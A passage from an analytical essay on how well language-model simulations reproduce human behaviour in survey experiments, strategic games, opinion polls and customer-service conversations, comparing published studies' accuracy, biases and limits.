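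The same error can ruin a real experiment that a researcher plans using a simulation. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a researcher who expects twice the true effect will recruit a quarter of the people required. An experiment meant to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect will have only about a 29 percent chance, and the researcher may well conclude that a useful letter does nothing.

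Dividing every prediction by two would fix this only if the factor were the same everywhere, which is unlikely. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, cite earlier work in which simulations overstated effects by 2 to 10 times and got the direction of significant effects wrong in 10 to 32 percent of cases.

Participants' inattention could explain some of the overstatement. If a letter moves the people who read it by 4 points, but half of the participants skim it and don't react, the average effect is 2 points. A model processes the whole letter every time, so unless it also simulates the skimming, its prediction will be closer to 4.

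Ranking alone is still very useful. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 for pilot testing, choosing among interventions and spotting published effects that need replication. Bickley notes that combining its predictions with human forecasts gave better results than either alone. Unfortunately, a ranking is also enough to help a propagandist choose messages. Ashokkumar's team tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts may still be able to pick the most damaging ones from a set that someone else has written.

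### Many treatments, one outcome

The ministry's choice among letters most resembles a megastudy, a large experiment that tests many treatments side by side. Kolluri and colleagues mention one that compared 25 ways of reducing partisan animosity. Ashokkumar and colleagues built a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. Correlations were lower in this archive but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

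Some of that drop may be a matter of arithmetic. When a simulator's errors are independent of the real effects, the correlation is

r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

where σ is the spread of the real effects and e is the spread of the errors, both as standard deviations. Take an e of 1 point. If an archive mixes very different experiments and σ is 2 points, r is 0.89. If the treatments all aim at one outcome and σ is only half a point, r is 0.45, with errors of exactly the same size. So a high correlation across unrelated experiments tells the ministry less than it seems to about whether a simulator can pick the best of ten similar letters.

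Simulators also have more trouble when the effect of one thing depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, a tax might reduce driving only where buses are cheap. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on automated interviewing, summarises a project in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model recovered 76 percent of the main effects and 47 percent of the interactions. This matters for the Lucas critique because the household that spends a permanent tax cut but saves a rebate shows an interaction between extra income and how long people expect it to last. A simulator that predicts the average response to extra money could miss this interaction completely.

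In the Nature study, GPT-4's predictions were generally accurate across demographic groups, but somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

### Training on 2.9 million answers

Ashokkumar and colleagues used off-the-shelf models. Kolluri and colleagues tried to improve on this by fine-tuning models on SocSci210, a dataset they built from 210 experiments in an American archive. It contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants. Each training example combines a participant's demographic traits, the text they read, a question and their answer. Kolluri and colleagues call the fine-tuned models Socrates.

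Their main score is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of human answers, as a fraction of the scale's length. Lower scores are better. They tested two kinds of novelty. In one, they trained on 170 studies and tested on 40 others. In the other, they trained on three quarters of the conditions and tested on the rest, so the training data usually included answers to the same question from people who had read something else.

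| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Spreading answers evenly | Resampled human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New study (Qwen2.5-14B) | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.125 |
| New condition of a known study (Llama 3 8B) | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

On new studies, tuning cut the distance by 26 percent, to 0.151, which took a small model past GPT-4o, at 0.174. But the improvement was from a very weak baseline, since the untuned model did no better than spreading its answers evenly across the scale. A distance of 0.151 still amounts to nine tenths of a point on a seven-point scale.

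On new conditions, the distance between the predictions and the human data fell by 71 percent, to less than the typical distance between the human data and a random resample of them. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that language models may already predict how a change of message influences people, and that their errors are mostly in the baseline answers, so the predictions become accurate once training corrects the baseline.

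This result may not show that Socrates can predict treatment effects, though, because most messages in survey experiments move people only a little. Suppose the average answer on a seven-point scale is 4.0 without a message and 4.2 with it. If someone predicts the second group's answers by reusing the first group's, the average will be off by 0.2 points, a distance of about 0.03 if the message moves nobody downwards. That is half of Socrates's distance, ignoring sampling noise, even though the forecast assumes that the message has no effect. Because the score is computed separately for each condition, it doesn't distinguish a model that has learned the effect of messages from one that has learned the usual answers to a question. Researchers could distinguish them by comparing simulated and real treatment effects, with a forecast of no change as a baseline.

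Matching the distribution also made the models worse at predicting individuals. On new studies, the Qwen model's accuracy for individual answers fell from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. This is unsurprising, because restoring a group's spread doesn't show which members gave the unusual answers. A different training method, which contrasts different participants' answers to the same question, raised individual accuracy to 74.0 percent but left the distance at 0.181. A developer therefore has to decide whether matching the distribution or predicting individuals matters more.

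The models needed little training data, which is useful for a researcher with a pilot study. Training on 10 percent of the participants in a study raised accuracy on people outside the training data from 71 to 75 percent, and further data added little. Kolluri and colleagues think larger models might gain more from further data. They used only American samples and closed questions, and their models are small and well behind the best models of late 2026.

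### How far ahead do other people think?

Researchers can also create untried treatments by changing the rules of a game, which can change the best move. In 2012 Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

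Someone who ignores the bonus asks for 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19 and, if right, takes home 39. One who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. The best request depends on how many steps the other player takes, so a simulator has to predict both how many steps people usually take and how many they expect others to take.

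Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, tried to reproduce human play in this game with many models. Nearly all the advanced approaches they used failed to match the distribution of human requests. The human results had been in print for more than a decade, so the models' exposure to social science didn't prevent these failures.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, succeeded with the same game and GPT-4o by adding a theory and some human data. They wrote prompts that describe different amounts of strategic reasoning, then searched for the mixture of simulated players that best fit Arad and Rubinstein's original results, which contain fewer than 200 observations.

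A good fit at this stage is weak evidence, because a researcher who tries enough prompts can nearly always find one that reproduces a given set of answers. Manning and Horton illustrate this with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another who has no say. If people with $20 give away between $6 and $9, a model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 will match them, but that instruction can't be followed when the sum is $5. Telling the model "You are self-interested but fair" might fit the $20 game equally well, and it still makes sense with $5. In Lucas's terms, this second prompt may express an invariant relationship rather than one merely fitted to the data.

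Splitting the $20 data into training and test halves can't distinguish the two prompts, because both would pass. Manning and Horton therefore require a prompt to work in a game with different rules. They compared their level-k players with simulated players based on historical figures, Myers-Briggs personality types and instructions to pick particular numbers. Some of these matched people in one version of the 11–20 game but not in others, while the level-k players did better than GPT-4o given no extra instructions.

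Manning and Horton then ran two tests with new human players. In the first, which used four new games with requests from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7, the level-k prompts reduced prediction error by 53 to 73 percent compared with GPT-4o alone. For some of these games, they predicted the new players' choices better than the most relevant of Arad and Rubinstein's human data did. For the second test, the researchers defined a population of 883,320 games by varying the available choices, the bonus and the way the money is shared. Some are cooperative, and in others one player's gain is the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. The simulated players had been fixed months before anyone designed these games. In the average game, they assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual moves as GPT-4o alone did.

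The level-k prompts also predicted moves better than two standard tools of economics: the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and the cognitive hierarchy model, which uses equations to represent players who reason to different depths. They gave the actual moves 1.38 times as much probability as the Nash equilibrium did and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did. The second comparison is more interesting because the cognitive hierarchy model contains much the same idea about people. GPT-4o seems to have contributed the ability to apply that idea sensibly to a game whose rules nobody had written into an equation.

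About three people played each game, so the result shows average accuracy across the population of games but can't show whether the forecast for any one game is accurate. Both authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that makes simulation software, though they preregistered the experiments.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, observe that researchers have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about people. Manning and Horton offer a narrow rule for prediction. A researcher lists the settings of interest in advance, draws some at random, tests people in them and uses the simulation's accuracy there to estimate its accuracy across the rest of the list. For a chatbot developer, the list might contain every combination of tone, speed and refund policy under consideration. It's less clear what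 other settings a finance ministry would list alongside a tax that it can introduce only once.

### When a few words change the meaning

The most ambitious simulator of behaviour in experiments is probably Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in Nature in 2025. They fine-tuned a Llama model on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, and claimed that it could simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

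*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) disputes this with a test on moral scenarios. It compares how people, Centaur, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini respond when the wording changes. A few words can reverse the meaning of such a scenario. In an invented example, a man locks up his shop either after checking that everyone has left or without checking. Most people would judge him very differently in the two cases, but a simulator that has learned which judgements go with which kinds of text may rate them similarly because the sentences are nearly identical. In the tests, the models' responses did not consistently agree with people's after the rewording, although Centaur and Llama 3.1 correlated better with people than the two GPT models did.

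This matters beyond moral psychology because the treatment in a survey experiment is often a change of a few words. A simulator whose answers barely change with the wording will understate the treatment's effect, whereas GPT-4 usually overstated effects in the Nature study.

The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that nothing justifies expecting a model's success on one set of inputs to extend to different inputs. It is right that there is no guarantee, but this is too pessimistic as a prediction, since GPT-4's success did extend to unpublished experiments and the level-k prompts carried over to 1,500 new games. The rewording tests are better read as showing where such success can stop. None of the four models is close to the best models of late 2026, and larger models may well handle a reversed clause better, but testing this requires human participants as well as models.

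*Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises a different objection to Centaur. Centaur's builders translated each experiment into text for the model, but the human participants did the original experiments, and nobody tested people on the text versions. A description of a spatial puzzle may be much harder, or easier, than the puzzle itself. So when the model's choices match the human data, they match what people did in a different task. The paper proposes giving human participants exactly the text that Centaur received. The difference between the two versions is smaller for survey experiments, whose participants mostly read text anyway, and larger for tasks that people do with their hands or with other people.

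### One detail changes and the model changes others

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, identify a problem that can spoil even a carefully worded simulation. Changing one detail of a prompt may also change how the model fills in details that the prompt leaves out. The simulated groups then differ in more than the treatment, which is called confounding.

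Suppose an experimenter tells a model the price of petrol and asks how far a driver travels each week, without mentioning buses. A high price may suggest a dense European city, and a low one an American suburb. In the invented numbers below, the higher price reduces everyone's driving by 5 km, whether or not they can take a bus.

| Price in the prompt | Distance without a bus nearby | Distance with a bus nearby | Share assumed to have a bus | Average distance |
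|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 km | 60 km | 20% | 92 km |
| High | 95 km | 55 km | 60% | 71 km |

The simulation shows a fall of 21 km, more than four times the real effect. In an experiment on people, random assignment prevents this error by giving both groups the same share of bus users. Assigning prices to simulated people at random doesn't prevent it, because the model creates the rest of each person's circumstances only after reading the price. The error could also make the tax seem to increase driving, if the model took the high price as a sign of a rich area where people own several cars.

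Researchers can address this by writing the missing details into the prompt and holding them constant, as Horton and colleagues did with the typical wage in their minimum-wage simulation. But they can't include every detail, and mentioning one draws attention to it. For example, a simulated driver who has just read that a bus passes every ten minutes is more likely to think of taking it than a real driver who has ignored the bus for years.

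An experimenter could instead explain that a researcher chose the price at random, so that it carries no information about the place. That works for a laboratory question but is less suitable for a real tax, because people draw conclusions from a tax, for instance about whether the government will raise it again next year. A ministry would want the simulated drivers to make those inferences while assuming that bus service stays the same.

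### Saying and doing

Even a flawless simulation of a survey experiment predicts how people would answer, which can differ from how they would act. If 30 percent of drivers tell a survey that they would drive less under a carbon tax and 10 percent later do, a perfect simulator of the survey predicts 30 percent. The gap can arise because it is easy to say you would drive less and inconvenient to do it.

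In October 2025, Colgate-Palmolive and PyMC Labs reported a simulation method that reached about 90 percent of the reliability of human surveys. They tested it on 57 American surveys of ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 human respondents. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the researchers compared the simulation with people's answers to hypothetical questions, not with their purchases. A simulation that matches survey answers may predict sales no better than the surveys do.

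Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, draws a related distinction between forecasting an outcome that someone can count, such as ballots, and measuring something as vague as opinion. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and says the academic disputes are about measurement and interpretation. On that view, a ministry could use a model to forecast fuel sales without claiming to have consulted drivers, then check the forecast against actual sales.

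One simulation of voters can be compared with real behavior. According to Stanford's business school, Shirani and Bayati used census data on 20,000 people to create simulated citizens and showed them messages based on a 2010 Facebook experiment on voting. A message that mentioned social connections raised turnout more than a purely informational one, as in the original experiment, but the effect was much stronger than among real people. The Facebook experiment is well known, so the model may have reproduced the direction of its result from its training data.

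Games are closer to real behavior than surveys are, because a player's choice affects what the player receives. But Manning and Horton predict initial play, before anyone has seen how others behave. A player who asked for 18 shekels and missed the bonus because the opponent asked for 17 might ask for 16 next time. Drivers paying a carbon tax can also learn from experience, week after week for years.

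## Opinion surveys: simulated individuals, groups and later dates

After picking its best letter, a ministry still has to learn how many people support the carbon tax, which groups oppose it and whether support is falling. Several companies now sell simulated respondents for this purpose. Their answers can be close to a real poll's on subjects that pollsters ask about frequently, but they tend to get worse as the question, group or date gets further from what those polls covered.

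### Copying people from interviews

Researchers often call a simulation of one particular person a digital twin. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five games for real money. In the 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant, with different amounts of information about that person in its prompt.

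Because people's own answers vary, the participants took the survey again two weeks later and gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time.

| Source of the prediction | Matches the participant's survey answer |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
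| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation covers two thirds of the distance between the score from giving everyone the most common answer and the retest score. The demographic simulation covers about a twentieth. Dividing the best simulation's score of 72.8 by the retest score of 79.5 gives 92 percent, but giving everyone the most common answer already gets 75 percent on that measure.

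An ideal simulation could also score above the 79.5 percent retest rate, so there is more room for improvement than it appears from the table. Suppose someone answers "agree" 70 percent of the time and "disagree" otherwise. Two of her answers will match 58 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts "agree" will be right 70 percent of the time.

The survey questions were only partly new to the simulations. Park and colleagues withheld the answer to each question under test, checked 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions for overlap, and dropped 27 survey questions. But simulations that were given survey answers still had the person's answers to the rest of the same questionnaire. The interviews also contained the answer to about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably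 has no supervisor at work.

The games were a new kind of task because participants had to act instead of describing themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given the interview and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, and those given only demographics missed by 0.27. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the two-hour interviews had not improved the predictions. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. A ministry with similar interviews could probably predict who would say they dislike the tax, but might learn little about who would drive less.

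(Three of the authors co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, though they collected the data before founding it.)

### New questions for the same people

The largest test of digital twins on new questions was less encouraging. It used the panel from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), 2,058 Americans who had each spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited them back for 19 new studies with 164 preregistered outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and 1,784 people took part. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each participant, with that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

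Accuracy in the table below is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. The correlation shows how well the twins' answers predicted which people would give higher or lower answers than others.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
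| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers helped the twins rank people, but the twins' predictions were not measurably closer to what each person said than predictions from 14 demographic facts. The ranking was still poor, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins' averages were off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly as accurate as asking ten people.

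One pair of results suggests that recall of published experiments makes twins seem more accurate than they are. People tend to keep a preselected option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic published experiment, but not in a newly designed one.

Park's simulations did much better on the survey than Peng's, although participants in both studies gave hours of information. The most likely reason is that Park's simulations predicted survey answers from similar survey answers. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion wouldn't be worth collecting to predict exercise habits. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, which may explain some of the difference, although Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no overall improvement over GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues' data are public, so someone could settle this by running Claude Opus 5.5 on them.

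### Better for individuals, worse for the total

Most synthetic polls are meant to estimate what a population thinks, and accuracy about individuals matters only as a means to that. The polling company Verasight has repeatedly tested how well such polls work, though it sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the results. It first wrote personas for 1,500 of its own respondents, listing their demographics, party and ideology. The best model, GPT-4o, came within about 4 percentage points of the real figure for approval of President Trump.

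Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, then switched to a newer model (GPT-5) and told it to reason step by step. They also gave it official records of whether each person had voted in 2024 and the person's opinion of Trump's tariffs. This version came within one point on how people intended to vote in the 2026 congressional elections. But of the four versions they compared, it was the least accurate on presidential approval, and its estimate of opinion on deporting immigrants was off by 11.3 points.

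The success on voting is easy to explain, because someone's party, ideology and voting record are almost enough to predict the answer. The failure on approval is harder to explain. Morris and colleagues think the model probably misassigned undecided people. They also report that the extra opinions improved the model's agreement with individuals but sometimes made the totals less accurate.

A simulation can get more individuals right than another and still estimate the group's total less accurately. In an invented example of 100 people, 40 approve of both the tariffs and the president, 5 approve only of the president, and 55 approve of neither, so the president's true approval is 45 percent. A simulation without data on their tariff views misclassifies 10 approvers as disapprovers and 10 disapprovers as approvers. It gets only 80 people right, but its approval estimate is exactly right because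 the errors cancel. A second simulation uses each person's view of the tariffs as their view of the president. It gets 95 people right but estimates approval at 40 percent, because all 5 of its errors count approvers as disapprovers.

The weight a language model gives to an opinion on tariffs is a guess, whereas a regression would estimate that weight from data. The model's success on the voting question does not show that the guess is a good one for predicting approval.

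Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) describe Verasight's later, more elaborate attempt in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* They drew 1,000 simulated citizens from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to assign them plausible politics. They then asked GPT-5.4 for the probability that each simulated citizen would choose each answer. The average error over 16 questions was 6.6 points.

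| Question | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress in 2026 | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| New tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Chance of voting for a new party | 10.1 |
| Taxes, spending and the deficit | 11.0 |

The first two errors are about as large as the sampling error in a real poll of 1,000 people. But party, ideology and past vote account for over 95 percent of the variation in those answers, and pollsters publish such answers all the time. When the company used GPT-5.2 to simulate 52 questions, many of them on nonpolitical subjects such as health, education and technology, the average error was 14.5 points. A carbon tax might become easier to simulate after the parties had fought over it for a year, but by then the ministry would have plenty of real polls.

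Increasing the number of simulated citizens from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because nearly all of the error came from the model and the politics assigned to the citizens.

### Too much agreement

Average support for the tax could be 5 out of 10 because nearly everyone is lukewarm, or because half the people strongly support it and half strongly oppose it. If a simulation gets the average right but the spread wrong, the ministry can't use it to find out which is the case.

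In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play participants in a large American election survey and rate social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those of the real participants, but its individual ratings varied much less from person to person. Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the distribution of ratings.

Newer models' answers still vary less than people's. In Peng's studies, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 produced 70 percent of the real spread when given demographics and 87 percent when given interviews and survey answers. In their tests, GPT-4o, a much older model, had shown little compression when given demographics, so the spread doesn't reliably improve from one generation to the next. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social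 Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half assessed the spread of behaviour. Most of those that did found less variation than among people.

Narrow spread also distorts the results of experiments. Psychologists often divide an effect by the standard deviation, so a simulation with 70 percent of the real spread would make a correct effect appear about 1.4 times its real size. In five experiments that Park's team repeated, the demographic simulations overstated effects by a median factor of 8.2, so narrow spread probably explains only a small part of the overstatement.

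### Which groups does a simulation get wrong?

A simulated public can also exaggerate the differences between groups and understate the differences within them. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the Pew Research Center's simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups, and that nearly all of them gave the same answer to some questions. This can happen when a model gives every member of a group the group's most likely answer. If 70 percent of rural drivers and 40 percent of city drivers oppose a tax, such a simulation shows every rural driver opposing it and no city driver doing so.

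Verasight found the opposite error between parties. Its simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too close to an even split, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The company had asked for probabilities instead of single answers, which avoids the jump to 100 percent. It had also assigned party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, so some of its Republicans may have ended up with liberal opinions. Since the direction of the error can depend on the method, a ministry can't correct for it by shrinking every simulated difference between groups by a fixed amount.

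Simulations are less accurate for some groups than for others. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that Pew's synthetic surveys were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's first simulation, which used GPT-4o-mini, was off by about 15 points on average for Black and Hispanic respondents. By 2026, Verasight's errors by race were mostly in the high single digits. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

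Richer information seems to narrow these gaps. In Park's study, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points when the simulations used demographics and 5.2 when they used interviews and survey answers. The participants' own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between groups, so some people may be harder to predict because their answers are less stable.

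All of these figures come from the United States, which is probably the easiest country to simulate. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues found that a model's default answers to international survey questions were closest to the opinions of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Naming another country in the prompt moved the answers closer to that country's, but they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Officials using Singapore's Echo would need to compare its results with the answers of real Singaporeans, because an error of 2 points on Trump's approval is little evidence of accuracy in Singapore.

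### Opinion moves, and so does the model

Simulated opinion can go wrong over time because public opinion shifts after the model's training cutoff and the model isn't updated. It can also go wrong when a company replaces the model and the new one gives different answers, even though public opinion hasn't changed.

Suppose a ministry surveys the same simulated citizens every month, and support for a carbon tax holds at 52 percent through May, then falls to 46 percent in June, when the supplier switches to a newer model. The drop may be an accident of the switch, or it may reflect a real change in opinion, if the newer model's training data include more recent news that turned people against the tax. Asking both models the June questions would show how much the switch mattered, but only a survey of real people could show which figure was right.

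If the ministry keeps using one model, its monthly figures stay comparable but rest on increasingly old information. Updating the model would lose that comparability. The ministry may not get to choose, because a supplier may change the model itself. Bisbee and colleagues found that the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. With an open-weight model, the ministry could keep its own copy.

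Verasight tried to fix the first problem by adding recent news to the prompt, but most answers got worse. The simulated citizens treated the briefing, and the national opinion they inferred from it, as instructions, so they converged on the same view. Moving each simulated person's probabilities halfway towards a separate AI estimate of national opinion worked better. This helped with recent events, but it means the result is partly a forecast from outside the simulation.

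The largest of Verasight's 16 errors, at 12.8 points, was on a question about an event after GPT-5.4's training. The question explained that the United States had struck Venezuela on January 3 and captured its president, then asked how much the respondent had heard about it. This gave the model the main facts, but it had no information about how heavily the news had covered them or who had been paying attention.

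A future election is an even cleaner test, because its result doesn't exist yet. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight simulated 1,000 voters in each of 14 states with GPT-6-sol, fixed the forecasts five weeks before the vote, and compared them with polling averages from the same day. The first row below is the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large misses.

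| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The polls did only slightly better. If we remove each method's average lean, the typical miss falls to about 6 points for the simulation and 5 for the polls. Verasight had matched its simulated population to the 2024 election result, so we would expect the simulation to lean Republican if voters had since moved towards the Democrats. But the polls also leaned Republican, so matching to the 2024 result can't be the whole explanation.

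The simulation did worst with young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These people's votes are the hardest to predict from past loyalties, and could easily account for a swing. Comparing GPT-6 with a forecast that repeated each state's 2024 margin would be useful, since a simulation could come fairly close to the polls using only information about which states are Republican.

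These findings are consistent with GPT-4's success in predicting the results of experiments that were unpublished at its training cutoff, because a message's effect on opinion may change more slowly than opinion itself.

### Asking a model to forget

Real elections are rare, so some researchers test simulations on the past by telling a model to answer as if it were, say, August 2001. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, use this method to study how people form expectations about inflation. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 200 participants in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, told it not to use anything that happened after the survey date, and showed some of the simulated people facts about inflation. They first reproduced an experiment that other economists had run on real people in ten rounds between 2018 and 2023, then extended it to more than 50 rounds going back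 to 1990.

To test the instruction, Wu and colleagues asked the simulated people about famous events at simulated dates shortly before and after each one. None showed knowledge of the September 11 attacks when the date was August 2001, and all did when it was October 2001. Wu and colleagues conclude that the instruction prevents hindsight.

I don't think the check can show that, because the model needs the date of the attacks to make simulated people deny knowing of them in August and confirm it in October. The check shows that GPT-4.1 can play someone who hasn't heard of an event. Hindsight can still affect a simulated person's numerical answers, even if no event is mentioned. A simulated shopper in early 2021 might say nothing about the coming rise in prices and still forecast 5 percent inflation where a real one would have said 3 percent. The model also didn't fully pass the check, since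 5 percent of the simulated people said in January 2020 that they knew of the declaration of a COVID-19 pandemic, which came in March.

The method is safer for estimating treatment effects than levels, because hindsight that raises every forecast equally cancels out in the comparison between groups. But it won't cancel out if simulated people who already "know" where inflation is going pay less attention to the facts they receive.

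In the real experiment, information about inflation changed people's expectations more when inflation was low. The simulation showed the same pattern more consistently, with correlations between the size of the effect and the inflation rate of 0.73 to 0.92, compared with 0.13 to 0.87 for people. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to less random noise, because they used the same simulated people in every round. That is plausible, but a model would also produce a consistent pattern if it had learned from economists' writing that people behave this way.

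A stronger test would use a model whose training data end before the survey date and so contain nothing about later events. Researchers could also give the same past survey to two otherwise similar models, one trained before the date and one after. If only the later model's forecasts moved towards what eventually happened, this would show hindsight that a yes-or-no question would not detect.

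## Simulated users compared with real users

Unlike a survey respondent, who answers fixed questions, a chatbot user responds to whatever the chatbot has just written. A simulated user who gives a little more information than a person would may therefore make the rest of the conversation easier for the assistant. Researchers have measured such differences by having people and models play the same customer, with the same goal and assistant. One researcher has compared simulated customers with real ones who were deciding whether to spend their own money.

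### The same customer, played by people and by models

Several of these comparisons use τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 115 tasks about online shopping and 50 about air travel. In one, a customer regrets buying a 500 ml water bottle and wants to change it to the 1,000 ml one they recently ordered, in a different material if necessary. Only the simulated customer sees these instructions. The assistant has the shop's policies and tools for looking up and changing orders, and must find out what the customer wants by talking to them. A program then passes the assistant only if the shop's database matches the one correct result and the assistant gave the customer any information the task required.

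In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 Americans play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task and GPT-5.2 as the assistant. They then had 31 models play the same customers with the same assistant. They measured how closely each model resembled the people on an index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores.

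| Part of the index | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Communication style | 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, against 1.0% of GPT-4o's |
| Amount and timing of information | People gave 2.6 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message, and one trained simulator gave 4.8 |
| Questions and uncertainty | 7.3% of people's messages expressed uncertainty, against 14.6% of GPT-4o's |
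| Reactions to errors | 8.4% of people's messages changed the plan, against 19.1% of GPT-4o's |
| The assistant's success rate | 63.6% with people, and up to 77.8% with simulators |
| Ratings of the assistant | GPT-5.1 rated the assistant as more humanlike than people did, by 55% of the scale |

The first four scores compare how often people and models do something. If the rate is h for people and m for the model, then

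score = 100 × 2 × min(m, h) ÷ (m + h)

GPT-4o therefore scores about 7 out of 100 for short messages. It scores about 48 for politeness, because 49.0 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3 percent of people's.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while people scored 92.7 when compared with other people. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, but the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. More capable models did tend to score higher within OpenAI's GPT series.

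The assistant succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. The transcripts suggest that simulated customers are easier to serve because they volunteer more information. A person returning an air purifier identified himself with just "Daiki Johnson 80273" and, when asked which order it was, replied "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in a full sentence and added, without being asked, that it didn't remember the order number. Its conversation took three turns, compared with eight for the person.

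GPT-5.1 also gave the same conversations higher overall scores than people did, by 18 percent of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the assistant had completed the task. The τ-bench program's pass rate is a poor guide to customer satisfaction too. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, people judged 70.6 percent successful.

The index measures reactions to errors by counting words such as "useless" or "instead" anywhere in a conversation, without checking whether the assistant had made a mistake. A simulated customer who complained at random, but as often as people do, would get full marks on this measure, yet would complain just as often about a new assistant that made no mistakes.

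Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human 6 percent, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one such prompt, so a better one might work.

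### Errors that an average hides

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied how the error varies between tasks and between groups of people. They ran the shopping tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant, then chose three tasks at each level of success, from 0 to 100 percent. About 40 people in each of nine groups (22 in one of them) played four customers each, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The main measure was the calibration error,

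E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations.

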